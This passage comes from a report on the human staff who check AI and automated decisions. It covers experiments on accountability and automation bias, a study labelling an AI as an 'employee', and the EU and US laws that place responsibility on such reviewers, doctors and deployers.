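Careful work also takes longer. In Wilkins' experiment, 40 people managed resources alongside a computer-controlled partner. Half expected an interview about their decisions, while the other half thought nobody was collecting data. Those who expected an interview shared more with their partner. They also took more time, according to *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which seems to describe the same experiment. The comparison favors accountability, since people who think nobody is recording their results have little reason to try. The extra time is a problem for the clerk, because at three minutes per claim instead of 2.4, the day's 200 claims would take ten hours instead of eight.

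These experiments were short, and Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. Most of them used simple aids rather than current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to depend on, so the effect may well carry over to current AI. But someone checking a long, fluent document from a language model has no gauge to check it against, and wanting to find the errors may not be enough.

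### Who is asking?

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the general research on accountability in 1999. Wilkins reports that accountability usually helped most when people learned, before making a decision, that they would have to justify it, and when they didn't know who their audience would be.

Holding people responsible is less likely to make them check better if they learn about it only after deciding, because by then they can only defend the decision. It is also less likely to help if they know what their audience wants to hear, because they can save a lot of thought by agreeing. In one of Tetlock's experiments, some people who expected to justify their position to someone who disagreed thought about the issue in a more complex way, while others just shifted their views.

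Real workers usually know whom they answer to. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with staff from several advertising agencies as participants. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. NaviHealth's case managers also knew what their supervisors wanted, which was for stays to match the prediction. Making them more accountable to those supervisors would hardly have encouraged them to question it.

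Tetlock himself is cautious about accountability as a remedy. He told the journalist Julie Beck that it "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good". A chapter in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls it "no panacea" for the failings of intelligence agencies and recommends careful field trials to check that it does more good than harm. Hall (2015) notes that accountability has reduced some cognitive biases and amplified others.

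Fear of blame could also make the clerk more suspicious without making them better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. Suppose the clerk now caught three of the software's four daily errors instead of two, but wrongly reversed 12 correct decisions instead of ten. Wrong decisions going out would rise from 12 a day to 13, leaving claimants slightly worse off.

The effect depends largely on what the clerk has to justify. Under what researchers call *process accountability*, people answer for how they reached a decision, so the clerk might have to show that they had opened the payslips. Under *outcome accountability*, people answer only for how the decision turned out, so the clerk would be in trouble for any wrong decision, however carefully they had checked the claim. Many researchers doubt that this improves judgement much. Yet a moral shield relies mostly on outcome accountability,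 because nobody asks how the clerk checked a claim until something goes wrong.

### A colleague called ALEX-3

If accountability makes people check better, they should check worse when they feel less accountable. An experiment from January 2026 provides some evidence on this, though press coverage has overstated how general its results are.

In a preliminary draft, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, 813 of the managers took part in the main experiment and passed an attention check.

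The managers had 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions, and finance managers got budget documents. A third of the managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, a third that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who had reported to them for six months, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee.

The managers then decided whether to ask someone else to review the documents too. Nearly everyone said yes when they had nothing to lose, so the researchers asked again with raffle-style tickets at stake. A manager who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, the managers divided 100 percentage points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system and the company's leaders.

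The table compares managers who thought they had used an AI tool with those who thought they were checking an AI employee's work:

| | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with AI employee | Companies with AI on their charts: AI tool | Companies with AI on their charts: change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 41% | 0 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Requested a review with tickets at stake | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
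| Accountability assigned to themselves | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared only among managers whose companies already had AI agents on their org charts. Krass says the same in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article for the MIT initiative where Wiles is a fellow.

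Other accounts leave out that calling the AI an employee changed very little for most managers. The Boston Consulting Group, which employs several of the researchers, summarises their *Harvard Business Review* article, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues), as a study of more than 1,200 managers who caught 18% fewer errors when the AI was labelled an employee. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also presents the effects as general. A reader of either would think that the label made most managers careless.

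The result for the smaller group also calls for some caution. If 23% of the 813 managers came from companies with AI on their charts, only about 60 were under each label. The differences in errors caught and reviews requested were statistically significant by the usual standard, but the shifts in accountability met only a looser one. The public part of the study's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), doesn't mention this group, and the full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers planned from the start to single it out. In the draft's favour, the same pattern did not appear when they divided the managers by company size, industry or how often they used AI.

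Wiles and colleagues think the label matters only at some companies because managers take the idea of an AI employee seriously only if their own company does. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles used a spreadsheet to explain how a label can shift blame. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think that Steve had made the mistake. One manager told the researchers that this already happens at the manager's company with an agent called Kevin.

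Speaking to Rogelberg, Kropp described the extra requests for review as "passing the buck". That's a bit unfair, because managers typically caught well under half the errors, so most of them were right to want a second reviewer. The draft shows that the AI employee label made managers' requests match their performance better at companies with AI on their charts. These managers checked less well but seem to have been more willing to get help. That might be fine in an office with a spare reviewer, but otherwise the extra requests would go to colleagues who are already busy.

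The experiment fits the idea that people check less carefully when they feel less accountable, but doesn't prove it. The researchers changed the label rather than accountability itself, and the label may have affected checking and feelings of accountability separately. For example, managers might expect an employee's work to need less correction than a tool's.

### One action left

All of those managers could flag any line. Faas and colleagues tested what happens when a system takes choices away. Their 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone, each ending in an emergency such as strong wind or a low battery. After each one, they had seven seconds to pick an action, such as landing or flying higher. One group could choose from six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI had greyed out all but four, two or one.

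In each of the first nine emergencies, only one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. The participants then rated how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

Participants with a single action felt less responsible than everyone else. Having two or four actions instead of six made no detectable difference. The single-action group was also the only one that made significantly better decisions, but the design more or less guaranteed this, since the one button they could press was always right. With a less accurate AI, the same restriction could have forced them to crash the drone.

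Faas and colleagues conclude that a system can be designed to remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But removing only some of the bad options didn't significantly improve decisions. In this experiment, the AI made people safer only when it left them nothing to decide, and it is hard to see why a person would be needed in that case.

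The participants with one action felt less responsible, but they didn't hold the drone's developer more responsible to make up for it. This casts some doubt on the idea that responsibility moves from one party to another. However, the study didn't measure how responsible they held the overseer's employer, which for most checkers would be the more important party.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper on the same experiment, reports that people with only one action also found the task less meaningful, and that the difference grew over the ten rounds. A year of approving a machine's only suggestion might have a much larger effect than ten short videos, though people might also get used to it.

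Among participants who had a choice, accuracy was about five percentage points higher for each extra point of felt autonomy on a seven-point scale. This would support giving checkers more say if feeling autonomous improved accuracy, but being accurate could instead have made participants feel more autonomous. They learned after each round whether they had saved the drone, and people who keep succeeding probably feel more in control.

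### Worse treatment of customers

The drone's AI was meant to help achieve a safe landing and served no commercial aim. In many workplaces, though, the software serves an organisation whose interests conflict with those of its customers. Two other experiments suggest that customers can suffer when such software leaves workers little say.

In the first study, 276 people did a simulated job with the help of a decision system. Those whose system restricted their autonomy behaved unethically more often than those with more freedom, in ways that disadvantaged customers and benefited the organisation. In the second, with 256 people, those with a restrictive system felt less personally responsible for the harm their decisions caused and attributed the responsibility to an authority, which could be a person or the technology itself.

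Psychologists call it *displacement of responsibility* when people believe that someone or something else is responsible for what they do. It is a form of moral disengagement, which lets people act against their own standards without feeling that they have done so. A checker might tell a customer "the system decided" only as an excuse, but a checker who believes it has less reason to ask whether the decision was right.

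These were simulations, so no real customer lost anything, and people may behave better when the customer is in front of them. But the result is a serious problem for deployers who restrict staff to prevent mistakes. The restriction may help if the software is accurate and fair, but if the software favours the organisation at the customer's expense, the restriction may also stop the one person in a position to object from hesitating.

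Some workers resist instead. Faas and colleagues cite Strich and colleagues' case study of loan officers whose job had become typing information into an AI system and passing on its decision. The officers began manipulating the information to influence the result. This gave them back some control, but they had to hide what they were doing, and it made them responsible for a new kind of wrongdoing.

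### Accountable without a choice

The experiments suggest that accountability improves checking by giving people a reason to look harder, which helps only if they can find errors and act on them. Skitka's students had accurate gauges and could ignore the aid. A clerk with the full file, enough time and the power to reverse a decision is in much the same position, and relieving that clerk of all responsibility would be a mistake.

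An employee who can't change a refusal gets no such benefit, because warning them that they will answer for the software's mistakes doesn't let them do anything differently. They may also feel less responsible for the refusal, as the people with a single action did for the crash, but others won't necessarily hold them less responsible. In the hospital vignettes, for instance, nurses got about as much blame with a badly set-up system as with a good one.

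On paper, the deployer has a responsible person approving every decision, but that person may feel like a messenger and check less carefully as a result. The employee can still face a complaint or a disciplinary meeting about a decision that never felt like theirs. Hall cites research linking accountability to tension at work, but other research links it to job satisfaction, so people don't necessarily dislike having to answer for what they do.

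A deployer could make employees feel more responsible without giving them any more control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer *pseudo-choices*, options that look meaningful but can't prevent the harm. In the tenth emergency in their study, which participants were rating, nobody had a meaningful choice because every action crashed the drone. People with two, four or six buttons still felt more responsible than people with one. So the finding that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice is less reassuring than Faas and colleagues suggest.

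## Where does the law place responsibility?

A checker's legal position doesn't depend on how responsible they feel. If a clerk approves a wrong decision and it harms someone, the clerk could face a claim for damages, a criminal charge, discipline by a professional body, or dismissal. Different people decide each of these, using different tests. A judge in a civil case must decide whether the clerk was negligent, whereas a manager may look only at the clerk's error count.

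An employer can take over the first of these almost completely, but not the other three.

### Who pays the damages?

In many countries, employers have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. English lawyers call this *vicarious liability*, and American lawyers often call it *respondeat superior*. The injured person doesn't have to show that the employer did anything wrong. They can usually sue the employee as well, but they have little reason to, since the employer has more money and probably insurance.

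In theory, the employer could then recover the money from the employee. In the English case *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and claimed the money back from the son, and the House of Lords allowed it. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. Other places limit these claims by law. California makes employers cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs, and German courts generally excuse an employee's slight negligence and split the loss between employer and employee for ordinary negligence.

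The claim that checkers bear the financial loss is mostly wrong for employees. It is more plausible for freelancers, whom vicarious liability often doesn't cover, and for officials who are personally liable under national rules, as Wagner believes EU border guards are.

Vicarious liability also means that a bank gains little by telling a court that the employee who checked the decision was careless, because the bank pays either way. The developer may gain a lot more, since the employee's carelessness could explain the harm without involving the software.

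### What an employer can't pay for

No one else can serve an employee's criminal sentence. Prosecutors can also charge companies, and the Paris court convicted Air France and Airbus, but in the Tempe case only Vasquez was convicted.

A British case that didn't involve AI shows how long a doctor can face criminal and professional consequences, regardless of who pays the damages. In February 2011 six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis in a Leicester hospital. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the junior doctor treating him, had made serious mistakes, but she was covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure had delayed blood test results for hours. In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge gave her a suspended prison sentence. A tribunal suspended her from practising for a year. Her regulator thought this was too lenient, and in January 2018 the High Court struck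 her off the medical register. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision seven months later.

Dismissal usually requires the least proof. Most American workers are employed *at will*, so an employer can fire them for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory or otherwise illegal. A clerk could lose their job over errors that a court wouldn't consider negligent, and the employer's liability insurance wouldn't replace the lost salary.

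### Why lawmakers require a human

Lawmakers who require human oversight are mainly trying to protect the people a system makes decisions about. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The people at risk are mostly patients, borrowers and job applicants.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, find three arguments in the literature for why oversight might make decisions fairer. A person might catch errors and bias. They can also answer for the result, which software can't, and respond to circumstances that the system ignores. In the paper's example, a teacher learns that a failing student has a learning disability or is looking after siblings at home and allows more time, whereas an automated grader with a fixed standard would fail the student.

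The weakest of the three arguments is that a person is needed to answer for the result. Software can't pay damages, but the company that uses it can, because institutions are legal persons and can be liable, as Porter and colleagues point out. A customer can therefore sue a bank over a refusal that no employee ever saw. The need for somebody to sue is a poor reason to put an individual employee in the loop, though the other two reasons might justify it.

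Four EU laws matter most to checkers. The fines below are maximums, and the percentages refer to annual worldwide turnover:

| Law | Who must act | Who pays if they don't | What the checker gains | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | the organisation making the decision | that organisation, up to €20 million or 4% | nothing directly | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | the developer and the deployer | either one, up to €15 million or 3% | training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit |
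| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | the platform | the platform, up to the GDPR maximum | training, authority, and protection from dismissal and discipline | national laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | the developer | the developer, in damages to injured people | somebody else for the victim to sue | products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### A reviewer who switches off a right

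Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as an automatic loan refusal. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which normally include letting the person give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

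Much depends on the word "solely". A bank has all these duties if software refuses loans by itself, but it can argue that it has none of them if an employee has to approve each refusal. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, complains that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections just by setting up human review departments, which shifts the burden to reviewers with little power. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, tells the public that processing is automated when it happens "without human intervention". A bank could easily take this to mean that any human intervention is enough to avoid the duties.

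Corrêa and colleagues cite guidance from Europe's data protection authorities that distinguishes meaningful oversight from a "token gesture". Oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. A bank therefore still has to meet the Article 22 duties if the employee it relies on has no power to overturn a refusal.

So Clyde overstates the loophole, but it is still a problem in practice. The customer gets a letter with an employee's name on it and can't tell whether that employee spent ten minutes or ten seconds on the file. Unless somebody investigates, a nominal reviewer benefits the bank as much as a real one and costs much less.

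The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a score produced by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. Corrêa and colleagues take the ruling to mean that human involvement must be able to influence the outcome. The ruling helps the bank employee who can see only a score, because it directs attention to the company that calculated it.

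In an earlier case about screening air passengers, the court required governments to give the officers who review the software's matches clear and precise rules to guide and support them. Such rules might help border guards, but they are of limited use to a guard who has 12 seconds per traveller.

Neither ruling protects the reviewer at work. Regulators fine the organisation, but Article 22 doesn't stop a bank from disciplining an employee who reverses too many refusals.

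The article may still change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025, but a draft compromise among member states seemed to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments agreed on their negotiating position only in October 2026 and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing text applies until those talks produce a new law.

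Britain has already replaced its version, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new rules depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement". Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging that has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The statute now includes a test for token reviewers, but it doesn't specify how many minutes an employer needs to allow for a meaningful review.

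### Trained and authorised, but not protected

The AI Act has much more detailed rules about checkers. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit, insurance and law enforcement. Article 14 requires the developer to build the system so that checkers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose checkers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

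This is close to a legal requirement to give the checker control, though it doesn't mention time. A regulator could reasonably decide that support includes enough time to read a file, in which case giving the hypothetical clerk only 2.4 minutes per claim might break the law. But the same article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. An office could argue that a training course and an override button are enough, and nobody has tested that argument because the rule isn't in force yet.

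Corrêa and colleagues worry that the developer decides which oversight measures a system needs without knowing the workplace, while the deployer, who does know it, mostly carries out the developer's measures. The Act doesn't require the two to work together before the system goes into use, although developers must monitor how it performs afterwards. The person who oversees the system is "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain", and may have to make up for gaps that neither company noticed.

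A small exercise described in AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) suggests how such gaps arise. Participants in Eindhoven played the developers, the users or the people affected by a system. All the groups received the same information, but each felt it had little control and assumed the others had more. The participants were only playing roles for an afternoon, but real developers and deployers could easily make the same assumption about each other.

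Penalties under the Act fall on "operators", which include developers and deployers but not a deployer's employees, such as the clerk. A self-employed radiologist who buys an AI tool could face penalties, because the radiologist is both the deployer and the person checking the tool's output.

The Act could still make an employee's position worse in other proceedings. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. This is sensible, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and a clerk who has taken a course on automation bias and then misses an error can no longer say that nobody warned them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that, when a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the developer's instructions. Those instructions could help a clerk who followed them carefully,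 but a lawyer could also use them to list what a hurried clerk failed to do.

Article 26 doesn't protect the clerk who oversees the software from dismissal or discipline. It requires the deployer to give the clerk authority to override the software, but it doesn't prevent the deployer from holding those overrides against the clerk in a performance review.

When software identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule might have prevented the wrongful arrest in Detroit. But it exempts police, border and asylum work where the second check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match can do the most damage in those settings.

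### Later than planned

All of this was supposed to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices

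If a system is already on the market when the rules start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but private companies have no such final deadline. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a developer can keep selling new copies of an old system if it has lawfully sold at least one before the rules start and hasn't materially changed the design.

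The bank's loan software might therefore never come under Article 26, while the clerk's office would have to comply by August 2030 at the latest. The exemption also gives a bank a reason to keep old software.

The July amendment weakened a training duty too. Since February 2025, all developers and deployers had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, whether or not the system was high-risk. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The amendment kept the stricter duty to choose trained overseers for high-risk systems, as the updated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

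### A law that protects the checker's job

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, whose software assigns work, sets pay and can remove workers from the platform. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

Article 10 requires a platform to employ enough people to oversee its automated decisions. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override the software. They must also be protected from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing this job. A platform that disciplined reviewers for missing a target like naviHealth's would probably have trouble defending that.

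If the reviewers find that a decision has infringed a worker's rights, the platform must act to prevent more like it, which may mean changing the system or switching it off. This matters to a checker because a repeated error then counts as a problem with the software. The hypothetical clerk, by contrast, could correct the same mistake about seasonal workers every day without anyone having to fix the cause.

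This protection has gaps. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account, but the directive doesn't expressly protect that person's job unless they also belong to the oversight team. The same is true of the contact person the platform must provide to explain decisions. The contact person must have competence, training and authority, which is more than the bank employee in the opening example had. But if they tell a courier that the software was wrong and their manager objects, Article 10 may not protect them.

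It might also be hard to prove why a reviewer lost their job. If a courier shows facts suggesting that a platform fired them for using their rights under the directive, the platform has to prove that it had another reason. That rule covers people who do platform work, so it doesn't seem to cover an office employee who reviews the platform's decisions. A reviewer may therefore have to prove that they were fired for overriding decisions, while the platform says the reason was lateness or a poor attitude.

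Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by the day before, Simet and Bacciarelli report, and only four countries met the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (2026). A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law does, so reviewers in the other 23 countries can't yet rely on it against a platform. The Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

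Even when every country has complied, the protection will cover only digital labour platforms. A nurse who overrides a hospital's software or a clerk who overrides a benefits system will have to rely on ordinary employment law.

### Why clinicians become liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues' term "liability sink" fits clinicians well for three reasons. A doctor owes a duty of care directly to the patient, but the developer has usually dealt only with the hospital. The developer can also describe its product as support for a decision that the doctor makes. Finally, a court will compare the doctor with a reasonable doctor, who is supposed to exercise judgement, so "the software recommended it" isn't a defence by itself. Having followed the software may still help the doctor, since the mock jurors were more lenient towards doctors who had followed an AI's advice.

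The metaphor fits financial liability less well. In the English NHS, a state-backed scheme pays negligence claims against hospital staff, and in the United States a malpractice insurer or hospital usually pays. But when an American insurer pays a claim on a doctor's behalf, it must still report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals check when they take on doctors. Payments made only on the hospital's behalf aren't reported. So a doctor who misses an error in an AI's output may have a settlement on record that future employers can see, while the developer has no entry in the database.

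Professional bodies have mostly confirmed that the doctor is responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license American doctors, published guidance in 2024 that holds doctors accountable for how they use AI. Doctors should be ready to justify following an AI recommendation and should document their reasons for departing from one. Britain's General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI.

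This is reasonable for a doctor who chose the tool and can ignore it, but much less so for one whose hospital requires its use. A 2019 policy of the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, would assign liability to whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm, and it singles out the developers of autonomous systems. Under the policy, an organisation should bear the liability if it makes the use of AI mandatory and this prevents doctors from reducing the risk.

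The association represents doctors, so it has an obvious interest in this position. But the principle is good, since a hospital that forces a tool on its staff has taken away the choice that justified holding them responsible. A policy of this kind doesn't bind courts, however, whereas licensing boards can end a career.

### Suing the developer

A European patient may soon find it easier to sue the developer. The EU's Product Liability Directive, revised in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The new version covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer that wasn't negligent is still liable for harm from a defective product, so a patient doesn't have to find out which engineer made a mistake.

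The patient still has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Both are hard to prove without access to the system, so courts can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, they can presume that the software was defective. They can also presume a defect, or that it caused the harm, when the claim is likely to be right but too complex for the patient to prove.

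The most useful rule for checkers concerns shared fault. If a defect and somebody else's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the victim. Suppose an AI misses a tumour because of a defect and the radiologist misses it too. The developer can't pay the patient only half on the grounds that the radiologist should have caught it. It may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards, if national law allows, but that dispute is between the two institutions.

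The directive weakens the legal version of the moral shield but doesn't remove it. The patient can still sue the hospital or the radiologist for negligence. The developer can also argue that the system wasn't defective, because it was sold for use with a human reviewer and the combination was safe enough. Courts would have to decide what users could reasonably expect. A patient could reply that reviewers predictably over-rely on such systems, citing the AI Act as proof that the problem was common knowledge.

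A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as if it were the manufacturer, so deployers can take on legal risk by customising what they buy. This might apply to a hospital that retrains a diagnostic model on its own patients' data.

The directive does not help most of the office workers in this report. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial losses. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit or is refused a loan would need another basis for a claim. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over harm from AI.

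### A doctor must sign the refusal

Several American states have responded to health insurers' use of software to refuse care by requiring a clinician to make the decision, rather than by making it easier to sue the developer.

Under California's law, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may refuse care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal personally, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

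The purpose is to protect patients, and a report about the insurer Cigna helps explain why lawmakers thought they needed it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed, the refusals would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. At the hypothetical clerk's pace, they would have taken 12,000 hours.

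The new laws make signing in batches much harder to defend. They regulate how the doctor thinks, but neither law sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. An insurer could hire more doctors, or it could give the same doctors the same number of files and remind them to use their independent judgement. Lawyers could then spend years arguing about whether the doctors did so, as they are doing in the nH Predict lawsuits.

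The main duties and penalties fall on the insurer. In California, a health plan that deliberately breaks the rules can be guilty of a crime. But the laws don't give the reviewing doctor special protection from being fired for approving too much care, and they can add to the doctor's own legal risk. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court ruled that the state medical board had authority over an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve a patient's gallbladder surgery. The insurer had argued that the refusal was a business decision about coverage, but the court treated it as a medical decision.

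An Arizona medical director who signs a bad refusal today would find it even harder to call it a business decision. Blaming the software wouldn't help either, because the law forbids relying on it alone.

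## How could responsibility be matched to control?

An employer can match a checker's responsibility to their control by giving them more control or by holding them responsible for less. More control usually costs money, because the checker needs time, information and training. Holding the checker responsible for less usually means that somebody more senior has to take responsibility instead, and they may not want to.

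### Test the checking first

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which would require a government agency to publish a written case for an algorithm and get public approval before using it for high-stakes decisions.

The written case would have to answer two questions. The first is whether an algorithm should play any part in the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the software. Otherwise the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, meaning that it has passed rigorous tests on the task and outsiders can inspect its code and data:

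| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows it helps | only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | mainly or only the algorithm | mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows it helps |

Green isn't asking for more checkers everywhere. In the bottom left cell, too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

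The second question is whether people can do the checking. The agency would run experiments, first with members of the public, because that is quick, and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. It could adopt the algorithm only if decisions improved and the staff could do what the agency expected of them. In 2022 Green found no policy that required such a test.

A test would have shown that the hypothetical benefits clerk catches only two of the software's four daily errors and wrongly reverses ten correct decisions. To estimate the clerk's detection rate to within about ten percentage points, the office would need about 100 software errors, which means 5,000 claims at an error rate of 2%. Working out the right answer to each claim, at the old pace of 24 minutes, would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. Planting errors would be quicker, but the clerk would then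 see more of them than in the real job and might be more alert. Still, the software saves the office the work of nine clerks, so the office could spare the time for the test.

For the approval stage, Green suggests adapting existing procedures. Under a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses it in public before voting. The ordinance shows that such a procedure is practical, though not that it leads to better choices.

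The proposal would also change who is held responsible when something goes wrong. If agency leaders adopted a flawed algorithm without evidence that staff could oversee it, they could no longer blame staff for failing to do so. Green would still hold staff accountable, but less so where the task was unreasonable. This would help the clerk even if staff got no better at catching errors, because a manager who complained about a missed error would have to show that a clerk could be expected to catch it.

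An agency could still game the test by giving people ten minutes per case and then allowing only 2.4 minutes on the job, so approval would have to cover the caseload as well. When the evidence is poor, Green would by default leave decisions to people, which isn't always safer. The clerk still got 5% of claims wrong when working alone. The plan also covers only government agencies, so it wouldn't apply to a bank.

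Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, similarly argues that human decision-makers should meet the same rigorous standards as AI. This could protect checkers, even though it sounds hard on them, because if most trained clerks fail a realistic test, the problem is probably the job.

### What makes a checker effective?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person is effective at overseeing a system if and only if they meet four conditions:

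- **causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- **epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would prevent the harm
- **self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive
- **fitting intentions:** they want to do the job properly

A worker has no causal power over a system if the stop button is broken, or if it works but others at work ignore whoever presses it. Self-control can fail for ordinary reasons as well as dramatic ones like a seizure. For example, oversight of a fleet of self-driving cars is ineffective if watching them is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

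Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions as enough for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If a well-meaning checker isn't effective, at least one of the first three conditions must be missing, and the checker isn't morally responsible. An employer therefore can't consistently accept that a conscientious clerk had no real chance of catching an error and also blame the clerk for missing it.

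This definition won't settle many arguments by itself. The conditions come in degrees, so the clerk and the manager can still disagree about whether 2.4 minutes was enough. Someone can also meet all four conditions and still miss an error. The definition also treats an unattractive option as a real one. NaviHealth's case managers could always ask for more days, so by this definition the length-of-stay target may have damaged their intentions rather than their causal power.

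Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. Accountability is the only one they mark as able to both help and harm the same condition, that overseers have fitting intentions. People who expect to explain themselves may try harder, but having to file a report after every override may discourage them from overriding. Another factor is role conflict, as when a hiring manager has to pick the strongest candidates and also make sure the software treats everyone fairly. Badly designed jobs can also lead people to override outputs needlessly, just to feel useful.

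The list comes from reasoning across law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, so it makes a good checklist but doesn't show which factor matters most. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about interface design, adds that people need to find the role meaningful and be able to master it. It concedes that designers may not be able to stop someone with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

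Some deployers won't want to pay for all this. Faas and colleagues think that limited knowledge and influence may matter less when the person is there mainly to improve performance rather than to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes. They may be right, but a deployer who chooses this cheaper arrangement shouldn't hold the person responsible for those outcomes.

### Mapping the loan refusal

Porter and colleagues offer a method for working out who is responsible for what. They try it on an imaginary accident in which a crewless ship loses contact with its remote operator and switches to autonomous mode. With salt built up on its cameras, the ship fails to identify another vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die in the collision.

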